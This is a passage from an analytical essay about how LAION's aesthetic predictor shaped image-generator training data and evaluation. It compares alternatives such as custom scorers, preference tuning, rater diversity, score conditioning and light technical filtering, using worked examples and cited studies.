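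*BlendFusion* (2026) applies the predictor to images even less like those it was trained on. It produces training images by rendering 3D scenes, and offers the predictor as an optional filter with a minimum score, alongside a check that each image matches its caption. The paper associates low scores with badly lit scenes, surfaces without detail and visible rendering errors, faults that most people would want to remove whatever their taste in art. Wrongly discarding an image also matters less here than in a collection of photographs, because a 3D artist can always render more scenes.

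### Developers who built their own scorers

Other developers have replaced the predictor, usually because they disagreed with its scores or wanted a scorer that suited their data. *ContentV* (2025), a report on a video generator, says that the aesthetic model trained on LAION is mainly meant for still images and is strongly biased toward high color contrast. ContentV's developers trained a scorer for video instead. After the generator's main training, they used the scorer to choose a million clips that ranked in the top 10% for both aesthetics and movement.

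*LTX-Video* (2025) describes a scorer trained on tens of thousands of pairs of images in which people had marked the more attractive one. The same network scores both images in a pair and is trained to give the preferred one the higher score. The developers removed images and videos below a minimum score, then fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring material. They kept the 2022 method of filtering by a learned score but trained the scorer on pairwise comparisons instead of ratings.

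Baidu rejected LAION's predictor and scored images with its own model. It used the scores to filter images and also to decide how often ERNIE-Image would train on each one. Software sorted the images into 10,000 narrow categories, and ERNIE-Image trained more often on the higher-scoring images in each category.

This avoids some of the problems with a single cut-off. A photograph of a vase is mostly compared with other photographs of vases, so it doesn't have to score as well as a sunset. But a category's share of the training also depends on its overall aesthetic score. If the scorer generally gives abstract paintings low scores, the generator will still train on fewer of them, though the best will come up more often than the worst.

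*WeLM-Image* (2026) also reports using an internal scorer, on a pool of about 600 million images narrowed down from roughly 5 billion. Its developers combined many comparisons between pairs of images into a ranking and trained the scorer to reproduce it. The comparisons could come from people or other models. If many came from models, the scores might reflect the taste of whoever rated images for those models, and those raters would be even harder to identify than Pressman's users.

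A new scorer ends the direct influence of the 2022 raters, but it doesn't make the raters more representative. *WeLM-Image* says its scorer captures the developers' "internal criteria for visually appealing and trainable images". Outsiders can't examine these criteria the way Taylor and colleagues examined LAION's. Baidu, however, has released its scorer and benchmark, so anyone can repeat the museum test with them.

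Some developers have dropped the filter altogether. After an experiment with filtered data, the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* removed only duplicates and AI-generated images from its collection at that stage, which left about 3 billion of 5 billion images. It kept images with flaws such as watermarks and blurry faces, and had the captions describe those flaws.

### The predictor as a yardstick

The predictor may now be used more often to test finished models than to filter training data, at least in published work on video. VBench, a set of tests for video generators, uses LAION's predictor to measure aesthetic quality. Later projects have copied this choice, including *Autoregressive View Model* (November 2026), which follows VBench in scoring every frame, dividing each score by ten and averaging the results.

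*Memento* (2026), a paper on generating long videos, uses the same predictor but converts the score $s$ differently:

$$s_{\text{Memento}} = \frac{s - 1}{9}$$

A video whose frames average 5.5 scores 0.55 by VBench's method and 0.50 by this one. That 0.05 gap is equivalent to half a point on the predictor's own scale. Readers who compare figures from different papers could therefore mistake a difference in calculation for one in aesthetic quality.

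Averaging the aesthetic score over frames also ignores movement. A slow pan across a pretty painting could score very well, as early video developers found when still shots of paintings scored highest. VBench and similar tests measure movement separately, but a developer could still raise the aesthetic score by making videos calmer and more painterly.

The predictor is now used in robotics too. *RoboPhys-3D* (2026) evaluates models that generate video of what a robot would see as it acts, and uses four learned scorers, including LAION's predictor and HPSv3, to judge how the video looks. Using several scorers is safer than relying on one, but these four are not fully independent, because HPSv3, like LAION's predictor, tends to reward conventional prettiness. It's also unclear why video of a robot's view should look attractive, as long as it is accurate.

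Ding and colleagues studied attacks that corrupt a generator's training data and measured the damage partly by the percentage of pictures that scored above 6.5 on the predictor, according to Taylor and colleagues. By this measure, an attack that turned landscapes into competent abstract paintings would look very destructive.

How much these scores affect the models depends on how developers use them. A score reported after a model is finished doesn't change the model. If a team trains ten versions and keeps the one with the highest score, the predictor influences the result, but only by affecting which of those ten the team keeps. The papers described here report the score alongside other measures of quality, which is weak evidence that it guides such choices. Still, researchers want to do well on the tests that others use, so the predictor can influence their work through a popular benchmark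 even if they don't use it to filter training images.

### Midjourney and the missing records

Buschek and Thorp write that Midjourney fine-tuned its model on the 5+ subset to make its pictures appeal more to users. This is the boldest claim about the predictor's reach, and their argument relies heavily on it because Midjourney is their example of a few people's taste shaping what the public gets.

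Buschek and Thorp give no source for this claim, and they wrongly call the 5+ subset the smallest. Schuhmann's announcement names Stable Diffusion 1 as the user of that subset and doesn't mention Midjourney. Buschek and Thorp may have applied a fact about Stable Diffusion to Midjourney as well.

The announcement doesn't refute Buschek and Thorp, however. It dates from August 2022, so it couldn't have covered anything Midjourney did later, and anyone could download the subsets without telling LAION. A statement from Midjourney about this particular subset, or training records that came out in a lawsuit, would be better evidence. An admission that Midjourney had used LAION-5B wouldn't be enough, since most of LAION-5B is not in the 5+ subset. Without better evidence, the claim is possible but unconfirmed. Buschek and Thorp also estimate that perhaps hundreds of commercial models have trained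 on LAION-5B, which they present as likely.

Stability AI used to disclose more about its training data. Its model cards for the first two versions of Stable Diffusion name LAION's data and describe the filters. According to Taylor and colleagues, the 2024 card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only a "wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". The filtering could have involved LAION's predictor, a newer aesthetic scorer, a safety classifier or all three. Taylor and colleagues think the growing secrecy may be a response to scrutiny of LAION and AI developers, including lawsuits against LAION and Stability AI over copyrighted images.

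LAION had good reason to withdraw LAION-5B in December 2023, because it contained child sexual abuse images, but the withdrawal made it harder for outsiders to check what earlier models had trained on. Re-LAION restored much of the data for new projects, and the MOSS engineers started with about 1.95 billion of its records. Re-LAION does not exactly match what Stable Diffusion's developers downloaded in 2022, because LAION removed entries before releasing it.

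The withdrawal of LAION-5B did little to stop people from using the predictor, a separate file of a few megabytes that works without the dataset. A company can run it on private images and never mention it. Outsiders can't reliably detect its use from the look of a company's pictures, because preference tuning on quite different ratings can produce the same polished style. The documented cases are therefore a minimum and are probably unrepresentative.

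### What preference tuning can restore

Developers now commonly tune a finished generator on people's choices between pictures. This might correct the effects of a biased filter, especially if the new raters are a more varied group, but how much it can correct depends on what the generator can still produce.

A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of pictures in which people preferred one to the other, while limiting how far it moves from the original. In the ideal case, the tuned model produces a picture $x$ with probability

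$$p_{\text{tuned}}(x) \propto p_{\text{original}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

where $R(x)$ measures how much people like the picture, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the original. Tuning therefore multiplies the chances that the generator already had. Suppose that 1% of its portraits are cubist, and that people like these enough to make them 20 times as likely relative to the others. Their share rises to about 17%. If only one portrait in a million is cubist, the same tuning raises the share to one in 50,000, and hardly anyone will notice. If the generator can't draw cubist portraits at all, there is nothing to multiply.

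Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, and the pairs may include pictures from outside the generator, which could teach it something new. But when people choose between the generator's own pictures, they can only reward what it already produces. This matters for text in images. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) sorted about 39 million images by aesthetic score and describes the low-scoring ones as unappealing, with too much text and too little color. Filtering out such images removes many examples of written text. If the generator then draws two posters with garbled text, choosing the prettier one won't teach it to spell.

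Preference tuning is more likely to change what a model draws by default. Stable Diffusion 1 may still be able to draw some unpopular styles that it rarely produces, because its early training was unfiltered. Tuning could make these styles more common if the new raters liked them. In Stable Diffusion 2, a style whose images never reached the cut-off would be harder to recover.

Tuning can also make the problem worse. For each image, let $e$ be the error that the model makes when it predicts how to remove the noise. Baidu's version of DPO compares the tuned model's errors on the preferred image ($+$) and the rejected one ($-$) with those of a frozen copy of the original:

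$$\Delta = \left(e^{+}_{\text{tuned}} - e^{+}_{\text{frozen}}\right) - \left(e^{-}_{\text{tuned}} - e^{-}_{\text{frozen}}\right)$$

Training pushes $\Delta$ as low as possible. The model can lower it by getting better at the preferred image or by getting worse at the rejected one, and there is no limit to how much worse it can get. Baidu warns that this can make the model's abilities collapse, so it adds separate penalties for errors on each image, weighted 0.35 for the preferred image and 0.15 for the rejected one. Without such penalties, a model could lose the ability to draw the kinds of picture that raters tend to reject, which may be much the same kinds that an aesthetic filter had already made rare.

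Baidu uses DPO only to "slightly adjust" ERNIE-Image and says that a few steps are enough when the original model is good. Before that, it fine-tunes the model on new images for popular uses, including posters, game screenshots, portraits and anime. Using both steps makes sense because new images add abilities, and preferences then adjust how the model uses them. But this is Baidu's account of its own method, and it includes no test of whether tuning could repair a gap left by a filter.

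Liang and colleagues blame filtering for their model's poor drawings of rare subjects such as the morpho butterfly, but they didn't test whether preference tuning could improve them. A useful follow-up would tune one copy of the filtered model on people's choices and another on some of the discarded butterfly pictures, then compare the results. The second copy would probably do better, but this approach requires someone to notice that the butterflies are missing from the training data. Verma, Rassin and colleagues' results on imitation suggest that the second copy might not need many pictures, although they studied images that were in the data from the beginning.

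## Whether other raters, several scores or no cut-off would do better

Preference tuning cannot easily bring back kinds of picture that a filter removed, so it matters how developers filter. People who disagree about the predictor also disagree about what should replace it. Some want different raters, some want several scores or a separate score for each person, and some would keep nearly all the images.

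An invented dataset of 1,000 images makes these proposals easier to compare. It contains 600 sharp landscapes, 300 blurred photographs and 100 abstract paintings. The raters are either skeptics or admirers of abstract art, and they agree about everything else.

| | Skeptics' rating | Admirers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Landscapes | 7 | 7 |
| Blurred photographs | 2 | 2 |
| Abstract paintings | 3 | 8 |

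Suppose 90% of the raters are skeptics and a predictor learns the exact average rating for each kind of picture. Abstract paintings then score 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.5. A cut-off of 5 removes them along with the blurred photographs, so the generator trains only on landscapes.

### Recruiting different raters

Caldas Vianna wants to keep using ratings but collect them from other people, including people from the Global South and from marginalized cultures, and people who don't use image generators or even computers. Researchers would have to find some of them offline, which costs far more than running a Discord bot. He announces a project to do this but has no results yet.

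If a share $q$ of the raters are admirers, abstract paintings score $3 + 5q$. They pass a cut-off of 5 once admirers make up more than 40% of the raters, so raising the share from 39% to 41% changes the number of paintings kept from none to all 100. A cut-off of 6.5 would require more than 70% admirers. Broadening the group of raters can therefore keep abstract art in, but only if the group includes enough admirers for the chosen cut-off.

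Developers could avoid this by giving each image a separate score for each group and keeping any image that at least one group likes. The abstract paintings would then pass even if they had few admirers. But someone would have to decide which groups get their own score, and the filter would remove fewer images with every group they added.

Baidu instead selected its raters more strictly. Its engineers found that people's sensitivity to aesthetics varied a lot and that training did not reliably improve it, so they tested candidates first. They had raters compare pairs of images rather than score each one from 1 to 10, because a rater's standards can drift during a long session.

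These methods probably make the ratings more consistent, but they don't settle whose taste the ratings should represent. A test of taste needs right answers, and Baidu doesn't explain how it chose them. If skeptics of abstract art wrote the test, admirers might fail it, and abstract paintings would score 3 instead of the 8 they might get if admirers wrote it. Either way, one narrow group replaces another. A company may have good reasons to want a house style, but it shouldn't present the result as a neutral measure of quality.

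Even Baidu's screened professionals judged by different standards, so the results were inconsistent when several of them worked on the same tournament. Baidu therefore had each person complete a separate tournament and combined the labels afterwards. The combined scores can still hide the disagreement, as an average does.

### The argument over a single number

Taylor and colleagues think that changing the raters would not address the problem. They believe any attempt to represent beauty with "a single number will be deeply flawed", so they don't want a better universal score.

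The invented dataset supports part of their objection. Skeptics prefer landscapes to abstract paintings, and admirers have the opposite preference. A single score can't reproduce both orders, no matter how many people contribute to it. But both groups put blurred photographs last, which a single score can represent. The objection is therefore stronger against ranking good pictures than against removing bad ones.

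Using several scores doesn't fully avoid the problem either. A filter has to keep or discard each image, so developers must turn the scores into one decision. If they use a weighted sum of scores for realism, color and sharpness, the weights they choose play the same role as the 768 weights in LAION's predictor. But each weight would apply to a named quality, so outsiders could argue about it.

Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023), in *Correct for Whom?*, connect this argument to an older one in philosophy. Immanuel Kant held that when we call something beautiful, we imply that everyone else should agree, and that people disagree because personal interests get in the way. Researchers who average many ratings make a similar assumption when they treat individual differences as noise. Feminist philosophers reply that supposedly universal standards of taste tend to reflect the values of whoever had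 the power to set them. Goree and colleagues drew a testable prediction from each side. Average scores should predict everyone's choices about equally well if Kant is right, but much better for some people than for others if his critics are right.

To test this, they collected new judgments of photographs from AADB, an existing dataset with average aesthetic ratings. They recruited adults in the United States, mostly through university mailing lists, and kept the answers of 165 people. Each person judged about 100 pairs of photographs: 20 that everyone saw and 80 that no one else saw. For each pair, they picked the image they enjoyed more or answered that they enjoyed both, enjoyed neither, or found the two too different to compare.

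The researchers then used the old scores to predict the new answers. They predicted a preference if two scores differed by more than a set margin, and no preference otherwise. These predictions were right 42.7% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three outcomes. The 42.7% is a generous figure because the researchers used the margin that worked best for the old scores. For individual participants, accuracy ranged from 29% to 58%. Goree and colleagues conclude that no single set of scores would work well for everyone.

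However, much of that range could be due to chance, because each person's percentage comes from only 80 answers. If the scores were right 42.7% of the time for every participant, the standard deviation between people would still be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.427 \times 0.573}{80}} \approx 0.055$$

With 165 people, the results would then typically range from about 28% to 58%, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. There may still be real differences between people, but they are probably much smaller than the range suggests. The low average is better evidence against a single number, since it means the scores predicted most people's choices poorly. The wording may explain part of this, because AADB's raters had judged each photograph's aesthetics and not how much they enjoyed it.

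Participants' explanations help show why a single score fails. One wrote that they always picked the dogs. When asked whether they relied more on content or style, 59 said content, 21 said style and 73 said both.

The study also complicates Caldas Vianna's proposal, because age, gender, race, education and first language did not significantly predict whether someone would agree with the old scores. Recruiting a demographically balanced group might therefore add less variety of taste than its organizers expect. But the sample came mostly from one American university's mailing lists, so it can't show how the people Caldas Vianna wants to include, such as those in Lagos or Jakarta, would judge the same pictures.

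### Describing pictures instead of grading them

Taylor and colleagues would replace the general score with measurements that describe an image without judging it. One model might estimate how photorealistic a picture is, and another how closely it follows a particular visual tradition. They argue that measuring photorealism is harmless unless people treat it as a measure of how pictures ought to look.

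AVA, the set of contest photographs behind most of the predictor's training images, already had labels for 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure, which its creators made by grouping similar contests. Taylor and colleagues also mention Tencent's Hunyuan-DiT, an image generator whose developers aimed to improve its understanding of Chinese visual elements. Users can judge a stated aim like that more easily than a claim that a model makes beautiful pictures.

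In the invented dataset, a developer could score sharpness and abstraction separately, using the first score to find the 300 blurred photographs and the second to find the 100 abstract paintings. If the developer removes only the blurred photographs, the paintings make up 14% of the remaining 700 images. The developer could also reduce the paintings' share to 2% or raise it to 50%, but the abstraction score is no basis for choosing among these shares.

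Descriptive scores therefore don't settle who decides the mix of images, though they make the decision easier to see. A published rule that no more than 2% of images may be abstract paintings would invite complaints, whereas LAION's cut-off of 5 removed pictures without anyone having to state such a rule. Taylor and colleagues also doubt that companies will want to describe their models this way, because it is hard to claim a model is the best when different models suit different purposes.

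### Fitting scores to individuals

Another response to disagreement is to predict what each person likes. Goree and colleagues tested an existing method that starts with a general prediction and adjusts it using a few of that person's own choices, in this case those on the 20 shared pairs. They then checked its predictions on the person's other 80 pairs.

The adjustment did not significantly change average accuracy, but it roughly doubled the standard deviation between people, from 6.5 to 12.9 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 5.5 points, so personalization worked much better for some people than for others. It seems to have helped some participants and hurt others by similar amounts. Goree and colleagues suspect that it works when someone's 20 pairs resemble the other 80 and the method's list of features fits their taste. People's answering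 habits may also have contributed, since someone who usually answers "both" is easy to predict.

Twenty choices may be too few. Gilley had more success with a regression on written descriptions such as "amateurish or snapshot quality". With five to ten descriptions per person, the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the best earlier method. Gilley tested the method on Flickr-AES, a set of 40,000 photographs rated by 210 paid workers, and running it cost about $1 per person. The result comes from a self-published post that doesn't give the number of raters covered. The method also requires people to rate many pictures first, which most users of an image generator would not bother to do.

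A more basic problem with replacing LAION's filter with personal scores is that developers usually train one generator for all their users and choose its training data before they know who those users will be. A skeptic's score would discard the abstract paintings that an admirer's score would keep, but developers can make only one choice for a shared dataset. Personal scores are more useful after training, for example to sort four finished pictures by how much a particular user will probably like them. But sorting can't give an admirer abstract paintings if the generator never learned to make them.

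A middle course is to fit the score to a specific audience. Indiana University's page for the new judgments recommends collecting ratings from the intended users, on the intended kind of image, instead of relying on a standard benchmark. This makes sense for a company that sells pictures to architects, for example, but is harder to apply to a general-purpose generator.

### Giving the generator the score

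Developers could also keep all the images and condition the model on their scores, as LAION suggested in 2022. During training, the network receives the noisy image, its caption and its score, and learns how pictures with high and low scores differ. After training, a user chooses a score along with the prompt.

In the ideal case, the generator learns the probability of a picture $x$ given a caption $c$ and a score $s$. Weighting the results by how common each score is gives back the original mix:

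$$\sum_s p(s \mid c)\,p(x \mid c, s) = p(x \mid c)$$

So conditioning removes nothing from what the model can learn. But users don't ask for scores in the proportions found in the training data. If the abstract paintings in the example all score 3.5, a user who types "a picture" and chooses a score of 7 will get a landscape every time. Choosing 3.5 would bring the abstract paintings back, if the user knows to ask for a low score. Developers could instead use the skeptics' and admirers' averages as two separate inputs. An admirer could then ask for pictures that admirers rate 8.

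In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2025) tested conditioning in small generators with 360 million parameters, trained on about 16 million images. Their seven scores included measures of aesthetics, people's preferences and how well a picture matches its text. When generating, they normally set every score to its maximum and steered the model away from what it would draw with the lowest scores. The table shows their results on GenEval, the prompt-matching test, and their average aesthetic scores, which appear to use LAION's scale.

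| Model | GenEval | Average aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| No scores as input | 52 | 5.18 |
| Aesthetic score only | 33 | 6.65 |
| Seven scores | 57 | 6.28 |
| Seven scores, half the captions machine-written | 68 | 6.28 |
| Same model, aesthetic setting lowered to 0.625 | 75 | 5.24 |

The model that received only an aesthetic score drew pictures that scored higher on that measure but followed its prompts much less closely. Its result for drawing the right colors fell from 68 to 42, and for the right number of objects from 49 to 24. One explanation is that the highest score pulled its pictures towards a few popular subjects, whatever the prompt requested. A request for an abstract painting with a score of 7 would have a similar problem in the invented dataset, because no abstract painting in the training images has that score.

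The last two rows use the same trained model. Lowering only the aesthetic setting raised its GenEval score by seven points and lowered its aesthetic score by about one point. Someone who cares more about accuracy than prettiness can make that trade without retraining the model, which isn't possible with a filter.

However, this does not cleanly test conditioning against filtering. The training images included LAION-Aesthetics 6+, so the predictor had already selected many of them. Dufour and colleagues also compared their models with one trained on the same images without scores, rather than with one trained only on the high-scoring images.

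*SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) reports a more direct comparison, although it concerns image size, not beauty. Images below 512 pixels had been discarded in the later training of Stable Diffusion 1. For its successor SDXL, even a minimum of 256 pixels would have removed 39% of the images, so the developers kept the small images and gave the model each image's original size. They tested this idea with three models on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. FID, where lower is better, was 43.8 when they discarded the small images, 39.8 when they kept them, and 36.5 when they kept them and also gave the model the image sizes. Discarding left only 70,000 images, and Podell and colleagues blame overfitting for the poor result, so the gap might be smaller with billions of images.

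SDXL also seems to offer a working example with aesthetic scores. Its optional second model, the refiner, improves the details of a picture. A copy of the refiner's configuration on Hugging Face lists "aesthetic_score" as an input next to image size and cropping. According to Invoke's *Using the Refiner*, a help page for an image-making program, users can set one score to steer towards and another to steer away from.

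The refiner is a weaker example than this suggests. Its developers trained it on high-quality, high-resolution images, so they had still left some images out. It also works only on the last stages of removing noise, when the picture's subject and layout are mostly fixed. In one example from Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion XL* guide, the base model does the first 80% of the denoising. Changing the aesthetic score that late might alter textures or colors, but it could hardly turn a landscape into an abstract painting. The setting's documentation, visible in a code review on SemanticDiff, refers readers to section 2.2 of the SDXL paper for an explanation, but that section covers only size and cropping and doesn't test what the aesthetic setting does.

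Most people also leave settings like this alone. The documentation for ComfyUI, another image-making program, recommends an aesthetic score of 7.5 as the baseline for the refiner. If the refiner used LAION's scale, 7.5 is well above LAION's strictest cut-off of 6.5. A high default can bring back much of the filter's effect for users who never change it. A default is still easier to undo than a filter, because the unpopular pictures remain in the training data.

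Developers have published little evidence about how well conditioning on quality or aesthetic scores works. *IQA-Adapter*, a 2025 paper, describes the approach as largely unexplored.

### Removing only technical faults

A more modest remedy would be to return to the makers' original aim of removing obviously poor images, either by setting a much lower cut-off or by checking directly for faults such as severe blur. In the invented dataset, a cut-off of 2.5 removes the blurred photographs and keeps every abstract painting. Only this remedy, of those discussed here, needs no agreement about abstract art, because it relies only on the judgment that skeptics and admirers share.

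It works in the example partly because the skeptics dislike abstract paintings less than blurred photographs. If they rated abstract paintings 1 instead of 3, the paintings' average would fall to 1.7, below the 2 for blurred photographs. Any cut-off on the general score that removed the blurred photographs would then also remove the abstract paintings. LAION's predictor has this problem with the Metropolitan Museum's Greek and Roman objects, more than half of which would fail even a cut-off of 4.5. A separate score for blur would avoid the problem.

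Liang and colleagues found that mild filtering did slightly better than none and strict filtering did worse, which supports a light filter in general but doesn't show that people with different tastes agree about faults. The closest evidence for such agreement comes from Goree and colleagues, whose participants agreed with the old scores more often when two photographs differed strongly in color harmony, in content or in how well they used motion blur. This support is indirect, because color harmony is hardly a technical matter and the blur rating was for blur that improved a picture. Their full model, which also included demographics and subject matter, explained only 2.3% of the disagreement.

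An apparent flaw in a picture can be deliberate, as when photographers use long exposures to blur waterfalls and traffic. Rules that look purely technical can also do unexpected damage. The MOSS engineers found that their filter badly hurt their generator's ability to write text. Their later approach of keeping flawed images and describing the flaws in the captions may be safer. Users could then ask for a blurred photograph, and the generator would be less likely to produce one when they didn't.
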